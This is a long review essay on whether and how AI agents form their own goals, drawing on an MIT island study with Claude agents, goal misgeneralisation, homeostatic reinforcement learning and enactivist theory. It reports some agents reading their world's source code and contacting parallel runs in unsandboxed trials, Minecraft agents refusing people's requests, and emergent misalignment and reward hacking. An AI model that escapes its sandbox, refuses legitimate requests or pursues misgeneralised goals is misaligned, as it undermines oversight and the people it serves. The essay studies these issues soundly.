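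Nachkov and colleagues point out that such a model has probably never been trained to generate tasks. Its training rewarded it for solving problems set by others. They expect that developers could also use reinforcement to teach it to choose tasks. Their observations are qualitative and come from one small model, so they are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

### Thirty hours on an island

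In *Is this machine playing?*, Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT studied an agent without prompting it to do a task. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. If it threw the rock hard enough, the impact produced new cubes, but nobody told it this.

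Thirteen agents each started in the same state and ran for thirty hours. A program began each session with the word "Begin". Every hour it restored the island and cleared the agent's session, but kept the agent's files. One file was for events and another for knowledge and techniques. A third, which the agent could not change, described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

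The agents climbed, stacked towers, laid out pictures with the cubes, invented sports and ran experiments. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. One spent most of an hour spelling its name. Another drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It started each session by reviewing a list of earlier figures and picking a shape that was missing, such as an anchor or a butterfly. Some agents rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

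One agent had a note in its files that it had not yet juggled two blocks continuously. In its 22nd hour, it wrote a program to throw and catch the blocks, and recorded a success after ten cycles. It built a monument to this and then tried fifty cycles, which the program completed in 2.4 seconds. But a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing each block just after releasing it, so it cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule.

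This episode has most of the parts of a goal as Colas and colleagues define one. The agent had a description of a future result, a test for whether it had achieved that result, and enough commitment to carry the aim from one session to another. It also corrected the test when the test turned out to measure the wrong thing.

### What the agents learned

To test whether this activity was useful, the MIT group gave each agent one hour on each of four tasks in a fresh copy of the island. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen that had the same model but empty memory files.

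| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear gain; two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every tower was higher than 4 blocks |

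Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent must discover that the rock makes more cubes before it can build a third. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Experience did not improve the tallest tower, perhaps because an inexperienced agent can learn the necessary skills within the hour.

Since the two groups differed only in their files, any advantage must have come from what the experienced agents had written. The researchers confirmed this by editing the files. When they erased every mention of the rock technique from one agent's memory, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had discovered that it could throw a block much higher in mid-jump. When the researchers erased this discovery from its memory, it took 19 minutes to land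 a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which the researchers did not know was possible. The researchers had used a coding model to write the island's program, and the model had added a rule that thrown objects keep part of the thrower's speed. The agents therefore learned something about the island that the researchers could not have put in a prompt.

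Some of the agents' notes were false. One agent recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its tallest tower became significantly higher once the researchers removed this belief. Another recorded as "verified" that jumping gave almost no lift, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. A written goal or belief can persist after the session in which it made sense, and an agent that trusts its notes may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

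The researchers selected three agents for the editing experiments and ran each task five times with each version of the memory. The results are strong evidence that these particular notes mattered, but they don't show how often thirty hours of this kind would help.

### Where the goals came from

To test whether the goals came from the file that called the agent curious, the researchers ran five more agents without it. They also cut their additions to the system prompt to a few lines about the workspace and how to connect to the world. They found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up.

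They also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the file. These agents did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. So the description of a curious character was not necessary for Claude's behaviour and did not produce the same behaviour in the other models.

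This suggests that the goals came largely from the trained model, as supporters of the training view would expect, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with different default instructions. The agents without the curiosity file still had the instruction to continue and the memory file's request for techniques. The island also held little besides things to stack, throw and climb. A language model compared the runs by checking the agents' notes for a fixed list of activities, so it could have missed a change in how long or how playfully the agents did them.

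The researchers report that the model often ended its turn and waited for a user, so many sessions would have been short without the message to continue. Even with the message, agents that ran for several hours without a reset became less active and often got stuck in idle loops. The model came up with the juggling and the anchor. An architect could reasonably reply that the MIT group did build an architecture, with two kinds of long-term memory and a clock, though none of those parts generates, ranks or selects goals.

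The training view also implies that more capable models should set more goals for themselves. The MIT group compared Claude Opus 4.7 over ten hours with two of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A language model scored the transcripts on four features of play, such as self-imposed rules and returning to an activity with variations. Scores rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on each feature. This fits the prediction, although the model that scored the transcripts was also a Claude model and the three models differ in more than capability.

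What a model chooses to do also depends on the setting. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, but no world to act in, and told them to do what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent began with ant colonies, proposed an algorithm in which ants also mark bad routes, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by tracing through the code, which it could not run. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs reflecting philosophically on its own nature. On the island, a later Claude model was busy building, while a later GPT model did comparatively little. The versions differ, but the reversal makes it doubtful that a model has one fixed set of goals that it favours in every setting.

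An agent's own history adds to these influences. The thirteen Claude agents had the same model and the same starting point, but one became a climber and another drew pictures for most of its thirty hours. *OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar divergence among six long-running agents, based on several different models, that talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. Over time, most of their messages became unprompted, and the agents grew more distinct from one another. Here too, each agent's files may explain much of the divergence, since an agent with a list of 24 drawings, for example, has an obvious next goal.

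### When training produces the wrong goal

If goals can arise from training without anyone specifying them, they may not be the goals the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), following Langosco and colleagues (2022), distinguishes this from a failure of capability. Suppose a robot was rewarded for switching on a lamp that always stood by the window. If someone moves the lamp and the robot crashes into furniture on its way there, its capability has failed to generalise. If it drives smoothly to the window and stops, its goal has failed to generalise.

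The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. As *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

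The same thing happened in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right-hand corner. The agent learned to go to the corner. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys, although half of them had no use, apparently because they had come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

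*Institutional AI* calls these studies the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously. That claim is too strong if a goal must be a represented future state. An agent that has learned to move right whenever it can would behave the same way in CoinRun without representing the end of the level. The experiments do show that a reward does not always determine what a system will pursue, and that developers may not find out what it pursues until conditions change.

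In language models, the closest recent evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a finished model, after further training on a narrow set of examples, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this as another case of models generalising in unintended ways, alongside goal misgeneralisation. The examples that produce it include harmful advice, unpopular tastes in art and design, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

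As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one rule. A set of bad medical answers, for instance, fits both "give bad advice about medicine" and "write as someone who means harm", and a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people may adopt the second, broader pattern. This explanation is attractive because it connects the failure to the imitation stage, but it is an interpretation. Emergent misalignment is also weaker evidence about goals than CoinRun, because a model can give hostile answers on many subjects without working towards any particular result, whereas the CoinRun agent consistently went to one place.

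This view might even explain the activity on the island. If training rewarded a model for completing tasks, it may keep inventing and completing them when it has been given none and there is no reward, much as the CoinRun agent kept moving to the right. The agents were willing to rest and to drop projects halfway, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

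A designer can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a type of planner in which one component proposes targets and another estimates whether the agent can reach them. The second component can reject some mistaken targets before the agent acts on them. But it checks only whether a target is reachable, so it wouldn't reject a mistaken target that the agent can reach, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

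### Self-direction and obedience

The MIT researchers acknowledge that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They want agents to play only where appropriate and otherwise follow instructions strictly, and they warn that training for play alone could upset this balance. They had some experience of the problem from early trials without a secure sandbox, in which some agents read the source code of their world or came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some also inferred they were the subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

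Cloos is fairly optimistic. He told the Czech television channel ČT24, for its report on the study, *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, that such agents can explore and play when people let them and can also follow instructions exactly. The one-hour tests give this some support, because agents still worked on assigned tasks after spending thirty hours doing as they liked. But the tasks did not require them to abandon anything they were already doing.

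Project Sid, a 2024 experiment, placed many language-model agents in Minecraft. According to SlashGear's *Researchers Let AI Build Its Own Society And The Results Are Bizarre*, lead researcher Robert Yang told the BBC that agents sometimes refused a person's request, saying in effect that they wanted to do their own thing. SlashGear attributes this to agents becoming fixated on a goal. Having a goal involves some commitment to it, so designers can't remove this risk entirely without making agents that abandon tasks at the slightest distraction.

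### Whether the agents only replay human goals

The obvious objection to the training view is that these agents have no goals of their own and only reproduce what people in their training data wanted. Much of the evidence fits this objection. The small programs that Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose to write are standard beginners' exercises, and the researchers attribute them to patterns in its training data. Szeider thinks his agents' tendencies probably reflect their training data and the biases of their design. On the island, the agents played basketball and bowling, drew hearts and a Christmas tree, and built a memorial to a ring they had lost in the sea. A mind with no human influences would be unlikely to choose these activities.

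The MIT group replies that the agents can't only be replaying memorised examples, because the island did not exist when the model was trained and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This argument is convincing for the agents' actions. No text from before the experiment could have contained a ten-step route up the Spire, or the speed a block would inherit from a jump on this island. The agent that cancelled its juggling record was responding to a contradiction in its own data, which it could not have copied from anyone.

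But the argument is about means. An agent could take the goal of building a tower from human writing and still have to discover how to build one on the island. Its improvement on the four tasks would be the same whether the goals it practised with were borrowed or new. Fully answering the objection would require a goal that is hard to trace to human sources, and the best candidates are mixed. One agent, for example, had the ordinary human wish to wear the ring. It put the ring where the agent would reappear after a fall, then walked off the edge of the world. It recorded that it could not walk out of the ring again without jumping.

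Supporters of the training view can also question whether it matters that an agent's goals are borrowed. A child who builds a tower has usually seen one, and few people invent the sports they play. The agent and its circumstances still affect which goals it takes from its culture, when it drops them, and whether it notices that it has fooled itself. The island agents took up goals, dropped them, and noticed that they had fooled themselves, each to some degree. In the terms used earlier, they derived subgoals and selected goals from the vast space that language provides, but the evidence that they invented goals is weak. The study did not test whether their values changed, and since the network stayed fixed, any change would have had to come through their notes.

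It is also unclear what was going on inside the model. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a news report on the study, says that a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the behaviour impressive but wanted more evidence of the cognitive functions behind it. She told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing, but that the paper does not establish that they are. The MIT researchers accept that they have described behaviour without identifying the mechanism. An agent's written plan is useful evidence because researchers can compare it with what the agent does next, but the plan may not be what drives the behaviour. One of Szeider's agents predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems, but it read its own notes first and then explained in writing why that had been in character.

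## The self-maintenance view: only a system that keeps itself going has its own goals

On the self-maintenance view, a system has goals of its own only if it has to act in order to go on existing. A bacterium that stops taking in sugar eventually falls apart, so sugar is good for the bacterium whatever anyone else thinks of it. An agent on the island that answered every message with a full stop was as certain to get another session as one that climbed the Spire, and on this view that matters more than how inventive the agents were.

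Many of them belong to the enactive approach, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in 1991. Enactivists start from the living body and try to explain simple forms of action without internal representations. They therefore use "goal" more broadly than Elliot and Fryer did. For the simplest systems, "goal" means the same as "norm", a condition a process has to meet. A bacterium can have a goal in this sense without representing any future state.

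### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words that are as unclear as "agent" itself. For instance, a standard textbook counts anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which leaves "acting" undefined. They begin with a rough description most people could accept: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

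Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. One of their test cases is the Khepera, a wheeled robot small enough to run on a desk. We treat it as a single thing because its parts move around together and the whole does something its designer finds useful. But a desk, a pen and a lamp also form a "workplace" for the person who works there, though nothing in these objects makes them one system. Similarly, if someone counted the charging dock as part of the robot in our room, nothing about the robot would prove them wrong.

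Barandiaran and colleagues argue that not all agents can get their identity from an observer. If a system is an individual only because an observer picks it out, then another observer has to pick out the first one, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore define themselves. The argument is sound, but it still allows self-defining people to confer an identity on robots. To exclude robots, enactivists also need the claim that an identity given by others is not enough for agency. They take this claim from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people grant an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity.

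Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. Defining this by energy, so that an agent acts only when it powers the movement, would exclude a gliding bird, which directs its flight by adjusting its wings while the wind supplies most of the energy. A statistical measure of whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings would struggle to distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls, because their movements are almost the same apart from a split second at the edge.

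Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker requirement, that an agent sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with the world. If S is the state of the agent, E the state of its environment and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, they write

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, since each changes in response to both. Only the third is one-sided, because in it the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during some interval T. When the diver pushes off, her muscles replace the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall. The bird also changes its conditions when it tilts its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides which quantities count as conditions and which as ordinary variables, so this part of the definition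 still depends on the observer.

A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease meets both of these conditions. The person is an individual, and the movement comes from her own body, but we don't regard it as something she does. On this account, the tremor lacks a norm that it could meet or fail to meet. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature. The norm also has to come from the agent, so it isn't enough for an observer to judge that the movement went well.

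Their examples show how each condition can be absent while others hold.

| | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Activity meets its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
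| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why a simple cell qualifies

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the simplest system that meets all three conditions is a protocell, a minimal version of a living cell. A network of chemical reactions inside the protocell produces its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Because the cell produces its own boundary, the boundary doesn't depend on anyone's choice of what to study.

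The norms follow from what enactivists call precariousness. Most of the cell's reactions would eventually stop in isolation, and the membrane would decay without them, so the cell lasts only as long as the whole network keeps rebuilding itself. Some temperatures and chemicals therefore help it to persist and others destroy it. Enactivists conclude that the cell's own organisation sets a standard for what it ought to do. The cell also needs matter and energy from outside, so it has to regulate what it exchanges with its surroundings. A simple cell may pump ions through its membrane, and a bacterium may swim towards sugar by changing how it rotates its flagella.

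Self-production alone doesn't guarantee this activity. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, describe a cell whose surroundings supply everything it needs. It could keep producing itself without ever moving, but would disintegrate when conditions got worse. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement of adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is heading towards breakdown while it still has time to respond.

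Adaptivity helps exclude some awkward cases. A flock of birds holds together through the movements of its members, and three rules are enough to simulate one: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and stay near the centre. But Stapleton and Froese point out that a flock exists exactly when the birds follow these rules, so it has no intermediate state in which it is at risk and could correct itself. They think an ant colony is a better candidate, because its members regulate its levels of food and warmth.

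None of the conditions mentions being alive. In the formal definition, an autonomous system is a network in which every process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to die out if isolated. Chemical reactions fit this description, and patterns of brain activity or habits might too. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, expects that if anyone ever creates an artificial autonomous system, it will function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Egbert and colleagues (2023) provide some support from chemistry, describing simple non-living systems that preserve themselves by moving or otherwise changing how they interact with their surroundings.

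### Rewarding a return to balance

Engineers can't yet build a robot that produces its own parts as a cell does, so many have instead borrowed homeostasis, the regulation that living things need to keep their internal conditions within limits. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses homeostasis to define reward. The theory is about animals, but it applies just as easily to a robot.

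They describe the body by a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value or set point h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from all of its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D before − D after.

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 so that the model matches animal behaviour. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, the drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose the robot's only need is a full battery, and a short visit to the dock adds 10% of the battery's capacity.

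| Battery before | Battery after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.03 |

The same charge is worth almost six times as much to the nearly empty robot. If n and m were equal, both visits would be worth 0.10. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the robot is badly overheated as well, with a temperature deviation of 0.9, charging from 10% to 20% is worth only about 0.11, because the heat now accounts for much of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of the same effect in animals, where hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

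CLARION uses a similar calculation to rank goals the system can already consider, but this robot doesn't need any goals at the start. It learns by trial and error that docking raises its charge, and it is more strongly drawn to the dock when its battery is emptier.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose the robot lets its battery fall from 50% to 10% and then recharges it to 50%. Its drive rises from 0.25 to 0.81 and then returns to 0.25, so the robot loses 0.56 in reward and then gains 0.56. Without discounting, the loss and gain cancel out, and the robot has no reason to avoid this dangerous detour. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, the total is −0.56 + 0.9 × 0.56 = −0.056, which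 gives the robot a reason to avoid it.

The theory also explains how animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, apparently because their bodies were preparing for the drop. Simulated agents with a homeostatic reward learned the same response.

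### Bodies that can fail

In the basic theory, a deviation from the set point is unpleasant but does no damage. The robot can drive as well at 5% charge as at full charge. Later work has tried to make internal states matter more. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the agent's internal state keeps changing by itself, so the agent has to act continuously to stay near its set point.

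In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies, whereas engineers usually try to make robots robust. The bodies would be soft enough to suffer damage and have sensors to register their condition, so the robot would have to look after itself. A cut in its skin, for example, would threaten the robot itself as well as lower a number in its memory.

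*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines vulnerability more exactly, as a feedback loop in which a worse internal state is harder to improve. If a weak battery slows the robot down, the dock becomes harder to reach the longer the robot puts off recharging. Belikov's proposed fix for camping on a toy uses the same idea, but here the purpose is to give the agent something to protect.

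Researchers have since trained pairs of agents to maintain themselves. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), each agent senses its surroundings and its own internal state, and in one condition it also senses its partner's state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) summarises an experiment of this kind, in which agents that could only observe their partner's need did not help. They helped only when their partner's need was part of their own drive, so that a partner's hunger raised that drive much as their own hunger did.

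The paper interprets this as evidence that care can grow out of self-maintenance once the "self" includes others. But the researchers, not the agents, extended the drive to include the partner, so the experiment supports only the more modest conclusion that knowing about a need doesn't motivate an agent unless its reward depends on that need.

*OpenLife* applied the idea of self-maintenance to six language-model agents. They had no assigned task, but each had a budget that served as a metabolism, and each had to earn its continued operation. During the roughly twelve weeks the paper covers, people created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made some of the changes the agents requested. *OpenLife* describes itself as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It had no comparison group without a budget, so it can't show whether the budget changed what the agents wanted.

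### Habits that keep themselves going

Some enactivists look for self-maintenance in behaviour rather than in the body. Each time a person smokes after a meal, the habit gets stronger and the next cigarette becomes more likely. Habits tend to fade when people stop practising them. Woolford and Egbert (2022) describe a habit as a precarious structure that sustains itself by reproducing the conditions for its own performance, and compare its role in behaviour to that of the cell in biology.

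*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) studies a simulated robot with two wheels and a controller that forms such habits. The controller keeps a collection of records, each of which contains a combination of sensor readings and motor settings, how these were changing at the time, and a weight. When the robot is in a situation similar to a recorded one, its motors change much as they did then. The weight of each record falls steadily, and rises only when the robot comes close to that situation again:

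change in weight = −decay + reinforcement × closeness.

A record stops having any effect when its weight reaches zero. In unfamiliar situations, the robot moves at random. The paper compares these records to the dirt paths that students wear across a campus lawn. People tend to follow an existing path, but the grass grows back where too few walk.

The robot shared its world with a moving source of light and sound, and had a sensor for either the light or the sound. The researchers ran ten trials with each kind of sensor and analysed one of each in detail, choosing trials in which the robot showed a variety of habits and returned to old ones. One habit of the robot with the light sensor was to drive in loops with squarish corners, avoiding the light. Another was to chase the light. It gave up the loops for a time and later resumed them briefly on three occasions. In some of the other trials,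 the robot quickly settled into a single pattern and stayed with it.

No reward or target made the robot chase the light or avoid it. The loops lasted because each time the robot drove them, it renewed the records that produced them. Enactivists argue that such a habit has a problem of its own, how to persist, and that robots should have their own problems before we ask them to solve ours. Woolford and Egbert also examined a heavily simplified version of the controller in *Behavioural variety of a node-based sensorimotor-to-motor map* (2020) to understand its dynamics. In a 2023 thesis, Woolford used three new models of self-maintaining habits to control simulated robots and reported examples of adaptive behaviour.

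These habits are very different from goals in the psychologists' sense. The robot doesn't represent the next loop or want its result, and by Bouton's test its behaviour would count as the opposite of goal-directed. If there is an agent here, it is also unclear whether the robot or the habit is that agent, since the robot would be no worse off if the loops died out.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), including Oudeyer, build even less into their starting world. They use cellular automata, in which simple local rules update every cell of a grid, and ask how a pattern could form that maintains itself, senses and acts. The grid contains no robot at the outset, so no designer has set the boundary between a robot and its surroundings.

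### What the robot stands to lose

The objection that a designer wrote all the goals in an architecture also applies to homeostatic robots. An engineer chose battery charge as the robot's need, set its ideal value at 100% and wrote the reward formula, so keeping the battery charged seems to be another goal that a designer wrote.

Enactivists largely agree. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. They require that the agent's behaviour affects whether its organisation survives. Stapleton and Froese likewise point out that the existence of robots as agents doesn't directly depend on what they do. When our robot's battery runs out, its motors and memory stay as they are, and someone can recharge it a year later. A cell without energy starts to decompose. On this account, the cell's energy supply matters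 to the cell itself, unlike the robot's battery reading, which matters to its owner.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) illustrates how loosely a designed need can be connected to its purpose. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with every step. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, which is 0.75 at the start. The agent earns a reward for lowering this drive, and up to 1 for reaching the goal. Some agents can also take an action that resets all three needs to zero.

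Resetting the needs at the start gives the agent a reward of 0.75, but it can't keep gaining reward by repeating the reset. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each has risen to only about 0.06 after ten steps. A second reset then gives about 0.01, which only offsets the reward the agent lost as the needs grew. Metoyer proves that an agent that never reaches the goal can't get more than 0.75 in total. An agent that resets its needs once and then walks to the goal can get about 1.7.

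Even so, agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On another task, they learned in none of 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it. Agents with the reset action kept choosing almost at random, so they had failed to learn, even though the reward still favoured solving the task. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the first task in every run. The experiments used one learning algorithm and two small worlds, and other algorithms might do better.

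An enactivist would stress that resetting the needs had no other consequences. An agent with high needs was no weaker than one with low needs, so a false reading could not harm it. An animal that could switch off its hunger, by contrast, would soon starve. But the risk of harm doesn't prevent such mistakes. Animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that its sweet taste makes the brain overestimate how much the food will reduce a need.

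How a system behaves to survive doesn't show whether it has anything at stake. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents trained only to maximise empowerment, their control over what happens next, with no bodily needs in their objective. In Crafter, a simple survival game, they learned to dodge and kill enemies, because dying would end their control. They also learned to gather materials and make tools, which agents rewarded for staying alive did not. An observer could easily think the empowerment-trained agents were protecting something that mattered to them.

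The enactivist answer is stronger against the battery example than against artificial agents in general, because it allows that a designed system could have its own goals. If engineers built a robot whose activity rebuilt its own working parts, their planning would not count against it. It is harder to say whether the habits in the simulated robot already qualify. Their records decay only because a programmer wrote a decay term, just as a programmer might make a battery variable fall. Enactivists can reply that the programmer did not choose which habits would survive, whereas an engineer chose a full battery as the robot's ideal. That difference is real, but it concerns who selected the norm. If someone deleted the decay term, the computer would preserve the records, whereas no one could keep a cell alive by removing its need for energy.

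## How much has to be built in before an agent can acquire goals

Every designer has to decide what a robot starts with, because a robot with nothing built in would do nothing. This includes designers who hope a robot's goals will come from its own experience. The programmer who wrote the decay term and the engineer who chose a full battery as the ideal both made this kind of decision. Designers disagree about which parts to build in.

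To acquire the goal of lighting the lamp, the robot in the room needs a goal space that includes a lit lamp, and a test for whether the lamp is lit. It needs a rule for choosing this goal over others. It also needs some basic actions, such as turning its wheels or closing its gripper, that it can combine to reach the switch. It starts with some prior knowledge, too. This may be the fact that switches control lamps, or only the assumption, built into its learning program, that similar situations have similar outcomes.

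| | Soar | Learning-progress robot | MAGELLAN | Island agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Programmers write the symbols | None | Researchers supply the sentences | Language, which the model learned in training |
| Success test | Programmers write the rules | None | Researchers supply it | Agents write their own |
| Selection rule | Fixed procedure, using written and learned preferences | Fixed rule: the action with the most learning progress | Fixed rule: mostly goals with the most progress | No explicit rule; the trained model chooses |
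| Basic actions | Programmers write the operators | Designers supply looking, biting and bashing | Researchers supply commands such as "grasp" | Researchers supply moving, jumping, throwing and so on |
| Prior knowledge | Hand-written rules | Choice of sensors and learning program | Small pre-trained language model | Large pre-trained language model |

Basic actions are the only part that people supply in all four designs. The table also shows why "how much is built in" works poorly as a single scale. The island agents started with what a large model had learned from human writing, while the robot on the play mat had nothing like it. Yet the island agents look the least engineered, because no particular designer supplied their goals, tests or choices.

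Researchers who want to build less into an agent often object to ready-made symbols. Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *DAC-h3*, point out that architectures such as Soar presuppose their symbols, and so can't explain how a robot would get them from its senses. Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, adds that a fixed set of elements limits what an agent can come to know, because the agent can only break its experience down into those elements. Serov extends the complaint to neural networks, arguing that someone who trains a network on photographs that all contain a certain object has already decided what the network will find.

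Everyone in this debate would build something in, though. Serov's own design begins with a "functional core". *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*, a defence of developmental robotics, notes that human infants have inborn circuits for the stretch reflex and for the rhythms of walking, but apparently none that coordinates the whole body. Several groups have therefore looked for a middle course, in which engineers build the machinery that handles goals and the robot supplies the goals.

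### GRAIL: a goal from a visible change

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016) presented GRAIL, an architecture that starts with an empty store of goals.

1. The robot moves about and happens to press the lamp switch, which changes its camera image.
2. It stores a picture of the change as a goal.
3. From its stored goals, it selects the one it has been getting better at fastest.
4. It assigns a small neural network to that goal, and the network tries out movements.
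5. It compares the camera image with the stored picture.
6. If they match, it generates its own learning signal, which strengthens the movements that led to the match.

The robot on the play mat did not take the second step. GRAIL also differs from systems such as the one in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), which generates its own goals but draws them from a task space with predefined parameters.

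GRAIL's designers still supplied the idea that a visible change is worth repeating, so the robot can only adopt a goal after achieving it by accident. It would never aim to cast the ball's shadow on the far wall unless it had already done so. The television would also fill the robot's store with pictures of static, which the selection rule would probably neglect but which would still take up space. The original experiments avoided such problems. Santucci and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot that only had to reach for things. According to *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories* (Schillaci, 2021), the robot's world contained a few round objects and its goals were black-and-white images.

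The original selector also ignored the current situation, so it might choose to practise putting a ball in a box when the gripper was empty. *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Interdependent Tasks* (2019) describes a version called M-GRAIL, which takes the situation into account and values a goal partly for the later goals it makes possible. Picking up the ball then remains worth practising after the robot has mastered it, as long as the robot has more to learn about putting it in the box.

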